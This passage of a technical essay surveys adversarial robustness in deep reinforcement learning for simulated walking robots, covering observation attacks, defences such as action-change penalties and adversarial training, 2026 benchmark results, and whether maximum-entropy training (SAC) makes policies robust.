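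The difference in lost return is even larger, because near a peak of Q the loss grows with the square of the shift. The worst false reading therefore reduces return by 17 times as much as a typical random one. With a curvature of −20, the losses are 1.8 and 0.11 points per action. An adversary can also keep pushing in the same direction. In the earlier model of a slowly contracting gait (ρ = 0.99), a constant error displaces the body about 14 times as far as independent errors of the same size. Combined with the factor of √17, the adversary can displace the body nearly 60 times as far as random signs typically do. A policy can therefore pass a sensor-noise test easily and still fail against an adversary with the same ε.

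With equal weights, the worst shift is √n times the typical one, where n is the number of inputs. For Ant, which has 105 inputs, the ratio is about 10. Unlike this example, real policies are nonlinear and output several torques. The same false observation determines all six of Walker2d's torques, so the adversary usually cannot shift each of them as far as possible.

The meaning of ε also depends on units. With raw Walker2d observations, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 5 centimetres in height or about 3 degrees in an angle, but only a negligible error in the velocity of a fast joint. Many PPO implementations first divide each input by its standard deviation, so ε is then measured in standard deviations of that input.

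### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give this problem a formal model, the state-adversarial MDP or SA-MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of readings that the adversary may show when the true state is s. The policy acts on the false reading ŝ, while the reward and the next state depend on s. The value of a policy π under the worst attack satisfies

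V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r(s,a) + γ V(s′) ], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ)

For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is the false reading and its reward is −r. An optimal adversary therefore exists under the usual conditions, and one can search for it with reinforcement learning.

The agent's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that some SA-MDPs have a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy can match in every state. They also prove that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state. Both results concern policies that respond only to the current observation.

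A toy walker with two states shows why. In state L it must push off with its left leg, and in state R with its right. The correct push earns one point and moves it to the other state, while the wrong one earns nothing and leaves it where it is. The adversary can show either reading in either state. With γ = 0.99:

| Policy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Push with the leg that the reading indicates | 0 |
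| Always push with the left leg | 1 from L, 0 from R |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 50 |
| Alternate legs, ignoring the reading | At least 99 |

The coin beats every deterministic policy that uses only the current reading. It isn't the best memoryless policy from every state, because a coin slightly biased towards the left leg does better from L and worse from R. Alternating legs, a deterministic policy with a memory of one action, beats the coin. Deterministic policies therefore fail in this example when they also lack memory.

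The adversary in the example has an unusually large budget. With ε = 0.05, it can make two states look identical only if each input differs by at most 0.1 between them. Most pairs of states this similar probably need similar torques, but the states just before and just after a foot touches the ground may need different ones.

### Why random actions do not correct a shifted mean

SAC and PPO draw each torque from a distribution centred on μ(s), rather than choosing at random between two different actions. A false reading moves the centre to μ(s + δ). If the centre shifts by 0.425 and the policy's standard deviation is 0.1, a draw reaches back to μ(s) about once in 100,000 steps. The policy still loses 1.8 points per action from the shift, and its randomness adds another 0.1 to the loss.

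Randomness makes the attack look smaller when it is measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss under attack by a constant times the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ). For a deterministic policy, the distance is 1 whenever the action changes at all. To apply the bound to DDPG, they add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its action. The distance is then about 0.4d/σ for a small change d in the mean, so more noise gives a smaller bound even though the mean shifts just as far.

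The bound is too loose to certify a walker. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects its constant to 2 max|r|/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000 max|r|, about 1% higher than the original, while two discounted returns can differ by at most 200 max|r|. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below 0.01, which at σ = 0.1 means a shift in the mean of less than 0.0025. In practice, it has served as a guide to what training should penalize.

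### Gradient attacks and learned adversaries

The simplest attacks follow a gradient. A critic attack keeps the critic's state input at the true state s and perturbs the actor's input in the direction that most lowers Q(s, μ(s + δ)). By the chain rule, this direction is −Kᵀ∇aQ, where K is the actor's Jacobian. A well-trained actor chooses actions where ∇aQ is close to zero, so a single gradient step may reflect little more than the critic's errors, and a policy may withstand it without being robust. The maximal action difference attack instead selects the observation that changes the action most, regardless of value.

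Robust SARSA, an attack introduced by Zhang and colleagues, trains a separate action-value network on episodes generated by the fixed policy. An added penalty keeps the network's estimates stable under small changes in the action, and the attack uses the network's gradient to alter the observation. In their PPO tests, random noise within the same perturbation limit did far less damage than Robust SARSA.

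SA-RL and PA-AD instead train an adversary by reinforcement learning. An SA-RL adversary outputs the false observation directly, which is 17 numbers on Walker2d and 105 on Ant. A PA-AD adversary outputs a target action for the agent (six numbers on Walker2d and eight on Ant), and a gradient search finds the permitted observation that brings the policy closest to that action. Because these adversaries learn from whole episodes, they can give up a little of their own reward early on to put the walker in a posture from which a later false observation topples it.

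Learned adversaries give the strictest tests in principle, but each one provides only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a badly trained adversary makes any policy look robust. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports attacks on each agent by 432 Robust SARSA, 600 SA-RL and 1,296 PA-AD adversaries, whereas earlier studies used between 30 and about 200. One Walker2d agent scored at least 4,701 against every SA-RL adversary but only 1,624 against the strongest Robust SARSA attack, even though SA-RL can in theory find the worst possible attack.

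Andam and colleagues also tested whether one set of adversaries would be strong against every agent. They trained six defences, attacked each with PA-AD adversaries in 432 configurations, and identified the most damaging 5% of configurations for each defence. These top configurations overlapped little between defences, so a researcher who reuses settings that worked against an older method may overestimate the robustness of a new one.

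### Penalizing changes in the action

The bound suggests a direct defence, which is to penalize the policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues add the largest such change to the actor's loss:

loss = E[ −Q(s, μ(s)) + κ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖₂ ]

where κ sets the weight of the penalty. For PPO the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. When the policy's standard deviations σᵢ do not depend on the state, it is

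max over ŝ in B(s) of ½ Σ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

Both versions act on the mean, but PPO can also reduce its penalty by widening its distribution. Doubling every σᵢ cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the mean any less sensitive to changes in the observation. A reduction achieved this way gives no protection if the policy later runs with its mean action.

Finding the worst ŝ is an optimization problem. A program can search for it by gradient ascent, with noise added because the gradient is zero at the starting point ŝ = s, but this search may miss the worst reading. Convex relaxation instead computes an interval that provably contains every output the network can give for readings in B(s), though the interval may be much wider than necessary. Andam and colleagues report that the original code for the noisy gradient search contained an error, which passed into later projects built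 on that code.

A smaller reaction to false readings also means a smaller reaction to true ones. In the scalar system x′ = 1.2x + u, let the policy be u = −k(x + δ), where the adversary chooses δ between −ε and ε. For gains k up to 1.2, the worst constant reading eventually holds x at a distance of kε/(k − 0.2):

| Gain k | Largest change in the action | Largest lasting deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20ε | 1.20ε |
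| 0.96 | 0.96ε | 1.26ε |
| 0.4 | 0.40ε | 2.00ε |
| 0.3 | 0.30ε | 3.00ε |

Cutting the gain from 1.2 to 0.3 makes the action four times less sensitive, but it makes the lasting deviation two and a half times larger because the weaker controller corrects real errors more slowly. So a policy that changes its action less is not necessarily safer in an unstable system, and a heavy penalty can be harmful.

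In the 2020 experiments, the penalty significantly improved the robustness of PPO and DDPG agents under the attacks then available. It also improved performance without an adversary in a number of tasks. The DDPG results are especially relevant to deterministic policies because the actor was deterministic in both training and use, and changing only its loss made it more robust.

Two later defences address the consequences of a changed action as well as the size of the change. Radial trains PPO on a pessimistic version of its usual loss, in which the false reading makes good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as the network's output interval allows. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the return if the attack continues, and favours actions for which that estimate is high. Andam and colleagues' study of regularization derives bounds on the loss under attack that combine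 the Radial or WocaR-RL term with an action-change penalty. In the Radial bound, the Radial term measures how bad the attacked actions are in states that the undisturbed policy visits, and the penalty accounts for the attacked robot ending up in other states.

### Training against a learned adversary

The alternative to a penalty is to let the agent experience the attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, call their method alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA:

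1. Hold the agent fixed and train an adversary to lower its return by choosing false readings.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent on episodes in which it sees those readings.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

They also found that a policy with an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step, can be more robust than one that uses only the current observation. This agrees with the two-state example, where remembering one action was enough to defeat the attack.

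Alternating training needs extra simulation for the adversary. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), earlier versions used twice as many training steps and worked only with on-policy algorithms such as PPO. The paper adapts the approach to off-policy actor-critic algorithms such as TD3 and SAC.

An attack of fixed size can also be too strong in one state and too weak in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. Hiding the agent's position in open ground does little harm, but hiding it on the bridge may make the task impossible, and the agent then learns nothing useful. Their rule limits the attack in each state so that a chosen fraction c of the value at stake remains attainable:

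value under attack ≥ worst value + c × (value without attack − worst value)

If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, c = 0.6 requires that at least 68 remain attainable. The program uses a slowly updated copy of the agent to train a critic that estimates the return for each attack size. It sets the limit to the largest of 40 candidate sizes that satisfies the rule. It then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution that exceeds the limit only 1% of the time, so the average attack is less than a quarter of the limit.

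Schott and colleagues took a SAC agent trained on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps and trained it under attack for another 30 million, with three seeds per setting. They limited the Euclidean length of δ. The main limit in their best setting was 0.3, which allows about 0.07 per input when spread evenly over 17 inputs. They then tested the agents at lengths from 0 to 0.2.

Agents trained at one fixed attack size did well near that size and worse at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size from a uniform distribution during training protected agents across a wider range of sizes. The adaptive rule with c = 0.6 gave the best overall combination of returns with and without attacks. In the main comparison, it was ahead at every nonzero attack size, but in the additional tests some agents trained for a particular size slightly outperformed it at that size.

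These results come from a single task, in which falling does not end the episode. Each attack was a single step along a gradient or in a random direction, and the study did not include adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. The main attack used the gradient of SAC's critic through the mean of its policy, so it targeted the deterministic part of a stochastic actor.

### Smoothing and certificates

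A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can do more than a stated amount of harm. Convex relaxation can certify the range of a single action. Randomized smoothing offers another route, which is to add Gaussian noise to the observation many times, run the policy on each noisy copy, and execute the average:

μ̄(s) = E[ μ(s + ζ) ], where each component of ζ has standard deviation σ

If the expectation is exact, μ̄ is also a deterministic policy. Noise on the observation therefore changes the mean action, which noise on the action cannot do.

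The guarantee follows from the overlap between two Gaussian distributions, one centred on the true reading and one on the false reading. For a torque limited to [−1,1],

|μ̄(s + δ) − μ̄(s)| ≤ 2 [ 2Φ(‖δ‖₂ / 2σ) − 1 ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.05 on 17 inputs, ‖δ‖₂ can be as large as 0.21. Noise of σ = 0.5 then guarantees that the torque changes by at most 0.33, whatever the network, while σ = 0.1 guarantees only 1.39 out of a possible 2. A useful certificate thus needs noise about ten times as large as the attack, and a policy trained on clean observations may walk badly when averaged over so much noise.

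Smoothing also cannot reduce the slope of a linear policy, because averaging the policy over symmetric noise leaves it unchanged. In the example with 17 weights of 0.5, the torque still shifts by 0.425 as long as it stays within the limits. Smoothing helps where the torque changes suddenly, because it spreads the change over a wider range of readings.

A bound on one action does not by itself bound the return. If the agent adds fresh noise to each reading, the same overlap argument can cover a whole episode, but it must include the perturbations from every step. Over 1,000 steps, their combined length can reach 0.21 × √1000 ≈ 6.6. At σ = 0.5, the two distributions hardly overlap, and the bound allows almost any loss of return. A practical controller also estimates the average from a finite number of samples, so the certificate holds only with some stated probability, and each decision requires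 many runs of the network.

### Attacked returns in 2026

The two studies by Andam and colleagues also introduce defences. The regularization study treats robustness as a constraint, requiring that the estimated loss under attack not exceed a set share of the nominal return. Training raises the weight of the robustness term when the estimate exceeds this limit and lowers it otherwise. RaC-SA applies this rule to the action-change penalty, and RaC-Radial applies it to Radial combined with that penalty. RaC-Mono, a related method based on worst-case values, requires that the return under attack not fall from one update to the next.

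The other study's method, adversarial importance sampling (Advis), estimates the return under attack from ordinary training episodes, without running an attack. For each recorded action, it estimates the probability under attack and divides it by the original probability. It then multiplies these ratios along the episode and weights the recorded rewards by the products. The products can vary enormously. If an attack shifts the mean of one torque by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight is 1.28 after one step and about 270,000 after 50. Advis therefore works on short stretches of an episode and increases ε gradually. It also needs a stochastic policy, so TD3 could not use it without changes, because under a deterministic policy any shift makes the recorded action impossible.

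The studies use the same budgets, network sizes and training lengths, and report identical scores for the defences they share, so one table combines their results. Each cell gives the nominal return, followed by the lowest return under any of the 2,328 attackers.

| Defence | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-change penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
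| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| ATLA, SA-RL adversary | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| ATLA, PA-AD adversary | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Radial + penalty | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL + penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
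| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

All these agents were trained using PPO with sampled actions, and none is a TD3 or DDPG actor. The regularization study evaluates the final policies deterministically. Of two Walker2d policies with nominal returns above 5,500, RaC-Radial keeps 83% of its return under attack and WocaR-RL keeps 3%. Both policies are deterministic when tested, so determinism at run time cannot explain this difference.

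Adding the action-change penalty to Radial or WocaR-RL raised the worst-case return on every task, and by more than 3,400 points on Walker2d. With the penalty alone, the worst-case return on Walker2d was 401. ATLA did badly here compared with its strong 2021 results, but Andam and colleagues tested it without the action-change penalty that earlier work had combined with it. Advis has the highest worst-case return on all three tasks among the separate methods in its own study, but it leads only on Hopper once the combined and constrained methods are included.

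Hopper remains the hardest case. The best return under attack, 1,569, is less than half of the best nominal return, whereas the best HalfCheetah agent keeps 96% of its own nominal return under an attack budget twice as large. Early termination on Hopper may contribute, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to conclude that it is the cause.

The constraint in the RaC methods does not guarantee that losses under attack stay within the permitted limit. On Hopper, RaC-Radial was trained with a permitted loss of 20% but lost 43%. On Walker2d, RaC-SA was trained with a permitted loss of 10% but lost 33%. Training uses approximate bounds to estimate the loss in discounted return, while the table reports undiscounted returns against real attackers.

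The scores probably overstate every method's robustness somewhat. Andam and colleagues ran the full set of attacks on several trained versions of each defence and reported the one that withstood them best. For each attacker, they also averaged only the middle half of the episode returns, which leaves out the worst quarter. A walker that fell immediately in one episode out of five could still score well. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial scored 4,644 with a standard deviation of 1,333, which suggests that some attacked episodes went much worse than the average.

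The ranking also depends on how many attackers the score includes. In a comparison of five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks, the agent with the best mean and median return failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while another agent had no such failures. On Walker2d, Advis has the better worst case, but the action-change penalty does better when the score averages over more than the strongest 2% of attackers.

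## What entropy regularization adds

SAC trains without an adversary or a penalty on changes in the action. The only disturbance it adds during training is the randomness of the policy's own actions, which its objective rewards. Researchers had long conjectured that this is enough to make a policy robust, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove it in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. A robot that runs with its mean action should keep the benefit if random actions during training led the policy to safer actions, but it loses the benefit if the robustness comes from sampling actions at run time.

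### Noise that the policy can adjust

SAC's maximum-entropy objective adds λ times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. Let Q include the entropy bonuses of later steps. If the policy can take any shape, the best distribution in state s is

π(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s,a) / λ )

Near a peak where Q has curvature −c along one torque, the entropy-regularized policy is approximately Gaussian with variance λ/c. At λ = 0.2, a curvature of −20 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of −400 gives 0.022. The policy therefore adds less noise where precision matters, which fixed exploration noise cannot do.

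Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with a point that moves across a plane and receives a large penalty for entering certain regions. The maximum-entropy policy had low entropy while passing those regions and higher entropy afterwards. When they added an L-shaped obstacle to the second half of the route, this policy often got around it. A policy trained without entropy regularization always hit the obstacle. Adding Gaussian noise to that policy's actions got it past the obstacle, but also made it enter the penalized regions.

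The policy's own noise lowers Q by an average of ½c × λ/c = λ/2 per torque, whether the peak is sharp or gentle. The objective favours gentle peaks because they allow more entropy. In the earlier example with a narrow bump of height 1.0 and a broad one of height 0.8, a Gaussian policy does best on the narrow bump when λ is below about 0.10 and on the broad one when λ is higher. The best policy is on the narrow bump with a standard deviation of 0.012 at λ = 0.05, and on the broad bump with a standard deviation of 0.20 at λ = 0.2.

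When both policies run deterministically, with sampling switched off, and the motor adds noise of 0.1, the policy trained at λ = 0.05 earns an average reward of 0.45 and the one trained at λ = 0.2 earns 0.76. The larger coefficient helped by moving the mean, so its benefit does not depend on sampling. The smaller coefficient gave no protection, although that policy was also stochastic in training.

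### How much noise default SAC uses

SAC's usual entropy target of −1 nat per torque corresponds to the Gaussian noise mentioned earlier, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, close to TD3's 0.1. This calculation uses the entropy of a Gaussian, ½ ln(2πeσ²), and leaves out the tanh at the actor's output, which distorts the distribution near the torque limits.

SAC's entropy target applies to an average over states. A Gaussian policy meets it whenever the geometric mean of its standard deviations is 0.09, for example with 0.02 in half of the states and 0.40 in the other half. If the two-bump state were the whole task, the target would require a standard deviation of 0.09 there, and the policy would earn 0.77 on the broad bump and 0.49 on the narrow one. In a longer task, SAC can stay precise in that state and meet the target by adding noise in others. Default SAC therefore does not guarantee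 that the policy avoids a narrow peak in any particular state.

### Two actions with rewards 2 and 1

The formal argument for robustness begins with a reinterpretation of the entropy bonus. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) uses a problem with one state and two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. When the entropy weight λ is 1, the best policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, in proportion to e² and e¹. Its expected reward is 1.73 and its entropy is 0.58, so the objective is 2.31.

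The same number is also a worst-case reward. Let an adversary choose any probabilities q(a) and change the rewards to

r′(a) = r(a) − ln q(a)

Against a policy π, the adversary's most harmful choice is q = π, which gives an expected reward of E[r] + H(π). With q = (0.73, 0.27), the rewards for the two actions become 2 + 0.31 and 1 + 1.31, so the agent gets 2.31 whichever it takes. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary sets q = (1, 0), and the agent gets 2.

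However, −ln q is never negative when q is a probability, so this adversary can only raise rewards. The deterministic policy still earns at least its original 2 points, and the stochastic policy does better only because it gains more from the increases the adversary is forced to make. The example explains the identity but does not show that a deterministic policy is fragile.

With continuous actions, q is a density and can exceed 1, so the adversary can lower rewards too. Against a deterministic policy, it can lower the reward for the chosen action without limit by concentrating q more and more tightly on that action. The policy's worst case is therefore minus infinity in every task, even where neighbouring actions would do just as well. Motor noise, by contrast, does less harm when the reward peak is broad than when it is narrow.

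### The theorems for rewards and dynamics

The 2021 paper extends the argument to whole episodes of T steps. The first theorem assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability. At λ = 1,

min over r̃ in R(π) of E[ Σ r̃(s,a) ] = E[ Σ r(s,a) + H(π(·|s)) ]

where R(π), the robust set, contains every reward function r̃ that satisfies

E[ Σ ln ∫ exp( r(s,a′) − r̃(s,a′) ) da′ ] ≤ ε

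and ε is the adversary's budget. The integral grows quickly if r̃ falls far below r for some action, so the set excludes rewards that are much worse than the original.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for finite state and action sets that includes both the budget and the entropy coefficient. A larger budget subtracts a constant from the worst case but does not change which policy is best. The worst-case reward is r(s,a) − λ ln π(a|s) − ε, so the adversary reduces the reward most for the actions the policy chooses most often.

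The second theorem concerns dynamics, and it requires a different reward in training. To do well on r under changed dynamics, the agent should maximize entropy together with the pessimistic reward

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) ln r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. Let J(π; p, r) be the maximum-entropy objective under dynamics p and reward r. Then

min over p̃ in P(π) of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T exp( J(π; p, r̄) )

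The robust set P(π) contains the new dynamics p̃ for which the average over episodes of Σ ln ∬ p(s′|s,a′)/p̃(s′|s,a′) da′ ds′ is at most a budget ε. This quantity is large when p̃ makes a common transition rare. A corollary gives the same lower bound for the ordinary return when the adversary can change both rewards and dynamics.

The budget would mean little if it could be close to zero. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that

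ε ≥ T × (average entropy of the policy)

A more random policy therefore has a larger robust set, which suggests that raising the entropy coefficient would increase robustness. The adversary can use its budget to make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

### How far the theorems apply to a walker

The guarantee for dynamics is a lower bound. Eysenbach and Levine state that a policy is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on, and that their robust set differs from those common in robust control. They also note that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute unless the randomness of the dynamics is the same everywhere.

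Other conditions fail for the standard simulated robots. The theorem requires the next state to have finite entropy, but in a deterministic simulator the next state has no spread, so its entropy is minus infinity. The bound on the budget holds only for discrete actions. With continuous torques, entropy can be negative. SAC's usual target on Walker2d is −6 nats per step, which would give a lower bound of −6T on the budget and so guarantee nothing.

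The factor 1/T also gives the reward little weight relative to entropy. In a 1,000-step episode, doubling the reward at every step raises J(π; p, r̄) by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in total. Raising the policy's entropy by 0.0007 nats per step has about the same effect. A walker that maximized this bound would act almost at random, very unlike one trained with SAC on the ordinary reward.

The theorem's robust set may not contain the relevant disturbance either. In one example, the next state is a linear function of state and action plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The adversary shifts the next state by β and raises the noise's standard deviation to √2, which incurs a penalty of ½β² plus a constant. Eysenbach and Levine note that the penalty would be infinite if the noise stayed at its original level. A constant push or a heavier leg shifts the next state without adding randomness, so it falls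 outside this set.

### Obstacles, buttons and pegs

The 2021 experiments test the idea more directly than the theorems can. In the pusher task, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal across an empty table, then placed blocks three centimetres wide across the direct path for the test. The policy trained with an entropy bonus often steered the puck around the blocks, while the baseline almost always ran into them.

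The entropy-trained policy again did better when an arm had to press a button whose position had changed. According to the appendix, the program made this change by shifting the observations so that the button appeared elsewhere. The test is therefore closer to a false sensor reading than to a change in the dynamics.

The baseline in these two tasks is labeled TD3 in the main text, but according to the appendix it was the same SAC code with an entropy coefficient near zero. The baseline's coefficient was 10⁻⁵ for the pusher and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the button, compared with 10⁻² and 10 in the regularized runs. This isolates the effect of the entropy bonus better than a comparison with TD3 would, but it doesn't test TD3 itself.

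In a third task, inserting a peg into a hole, an optimizer searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole for each policy. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the entropy-trained policy still succeeded, and at larger displacements both failed.

Eysenbach and Levine also trained policies with several entropy coefficients and displaced the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the pushing task. All the policies did well without the displacement, but only the one trained with the largest coefficient withstood larger displacements.

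These tests all involve manipulation, and none adds noise to a walking robot's actions. In the pusher test, the advantage also seems to depend on sampling actions. Every test episode started from the same state in a deterministic simulator, so only random actions could have produced the different routes around the blocks. If the arm always used its mean action, it would follow the same route every time and either always clear the blocks or always hit them.

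The paper tests policies under altered rewards on standard locomotion tasks. SAC and a baseline without an entropy bonus both earned high ordinary returns, but only SAC scored well under the worst-case reward r − ln π. Since the average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, the test mainly confirms that SAC maximizes its own objective.

### Changed masses

In a further comparison, this time on locomotion, Eysenbach and Levine ran SAC on the changed-mass benchmarks of Tessler and colleagues and compared it with DDPG and the two action-robust methods, PR-MDP and NR-MDP. They trained with five seeds and tested each final policy for 30 episodes. With a large entropy coefficient, SAC was at least competitive with the adversarial methods without needing an adversary. They conclude from their analysis and experiments that robustness requires a relatively large coefficient.

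SAC is also newer than DDPG, the algorithm on which the adversarial methods are built. To check whether this explained the result, Eysenbach and Levine tested the adversarial methods with networks as wide as SAC's, a second critic, or more exploration noise, making one change at a time. None of the changes helped much overall, although PR-MDP with wider networks became the best method on Hopper at large masses. The second critic generally made results worse, possibly because its pessimistic estimates weakened the adversary.

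Comparing large and small entropy coefficients is more informative because the algorithm stays the same. Both policies sample their actions during training, so if stochastic training were sufficient for robustness, the policy trained with the small coefficient should also have been robust.

### What remains under mean-action evaluation

Eysenbach and Levine (2019) note that many studies train a maximum-entropy policy and then evaluate its deterministic version, which suggests that the stochastic policy was not the real goal. They describe one case where sampling at run time matters. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and an agent without memory searches until it finds the cookie. If the agent always looks left, it will search forever when the cookie is in the right jar. Its best policy is to choose the left jar with probability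 2/3, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that remembers its first failure can be deterministic and needs 1.2 attempts on average.

A walker with noisy motors cannot retry after a fall, so the useful effect of entropy regularization would be a safer mean action. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Viability of Future Actions*. They trained SAC with fixed entropy coefficients, then ran each policy's mode, its most likely action, under added noise.

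Their explanation starts from the number of safe actions in each state. If a policy never takes an unsafe action, its entropy in a state with n safe actions is at most ln n. In a grid with four moves, the limit is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in open ground and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 beside a cliff. At λ = 4, the maximum entropy bonus is therefore about 1.15 points lower for each step along the edge, which is more than the one-point penalty for an extra move. As λ increases, the policy's most likely path moves away from the edge and takes longer to reach the goal.

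The effect depends on a penalty for failure. Without one, the agent could also gain entropy by taking unsafe actions. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the mode of the optimal policy safe, whereas the full stochastic policy always keeps some small probability of failure. In this setting, taking the mode is therefore safer than sampling. The necessary penalty grows with the entropy coefficient λ, and a high enough λ outweighs any fixed penalty.

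One continuous task rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees from upright, an angle its limited motor cannot hold. Tipping to 90 degrees counted as failure. Higher values of λ kept the pendulum closer to upright, which lowered its return. With uniform motor noise of up to half the maximum torque, the success rate was 16% at λ = 0.1, 96% at λ = 0.2, and 100% at λ = 0.3.

The Hopper results are less clear-cut. This table gives the average share of episodes in which the robot stayed within its health limits, over 25 seeds with 100 episodes each. The noise is uniform over the stated range.

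| Entropy coefficient | No noise | ±0.3 | ±0.5 | ±0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 59% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 94% | 67% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 99% | 92% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 85% | 83% | 60% |

Noise of ±0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.29, about three times that of the noise default SAC adds to its torques. A deterministic controller can tolerate it, since every policy in the table was deterministic when tested. The policies differed in the entropy coefficient used in training.

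Part of the improvement came from the hopper moving less. Returns fell as the coefficient rose, because the hopper learned a slower gait or, in some runs at high coefficients, stood still, which counts as success in the table. Results also varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 30 to 40 percentage points in many of the noisy conditions.

The study has no TD3 baseline and no run with λ = 0, and because it uses fixed coefficients, it does not show where SAC with automatic tuning would fall. Massiani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users who want robustness should avoid the common practice of reducing the coefficient during training.

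### When the task needs a precise action

The tendency to avoid states with few good actions is a problem when the task leads through such a state. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with actions between −1 and 1. In the first state, a negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 point and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point.

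The best policy goes to the good state and acts precisely. But at λ = 1, ignoring the slight discount, the values with entropy included are

good state: 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.61

bad state: −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.31

The logarithms contain the widths of the ranges of acceptable actions, 0.2 and 2. The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act entirely at random there. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, its mean action settled in the middle of the wrong half, while PPO chose the correct half. Using SAC's mean action therefore still leads to the bad state. The good state has the higher value once λ falls below 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87.

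SAC's choice is a mistake for the robot in this problem, whose motors are precise, but it would be right for a robot with noisy enough motors. If the motors add Gaussian noise of 0.1, an agent that aims at the centre of the safe range misses it 32% of the time and earns about −5.7 on average, much worse than the −1 it would get in the bad state. The bad state is the better choice for any noise above about 0.06.

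Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any state in an MDP with continuous actions, adding extra states can make the maximum-entropy policy choose any given distribution over actions at that state without changing the ordinary optimal policy. The construction shows that the gap between the two objectives can be arbitrarily large, but not how often real tasks contain such states.

In one of their practical tests, a quadrotor has to follow a path. SAC learned well under simplified dynamics but always failed under more realistic ones, where PPO could succeed. PPO also samples its actions during training, so this contrast concerns the entropy objective and other differences between the two algorithms, not determinism.

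The hopper that stands still and the SAC agent that chooses the bad state show the same preference. A large entropy coefficient works well when a task has a safe way to earn most of the reward, but it hurts performance when every good solution passes through states that require precise actions.

### Spreading out over states

Policy entropy rewards variety in individual actions, but the robot's route may not vary as a result. Ashlag and colleagues argue that it typically scatters the agent around one dominant path. In their illustration, a large obstacle on that path caused agents trained with policy entropy to fail, much as it did agents trained without it. In the pusher results, by contrast, random actions often led to another route, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the obstacle.

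Their alternative rewards the entropy of the distribution of visited states:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s,a) ] + λ H(d)

where d gives the share of time, discounted, that the policy spends in each state. A deterministic policy can have high state entropy if it moves through many states. To take different routes from the same starting state, though, an agent in a deterministic simulator still needs random actions or some other source of variety.

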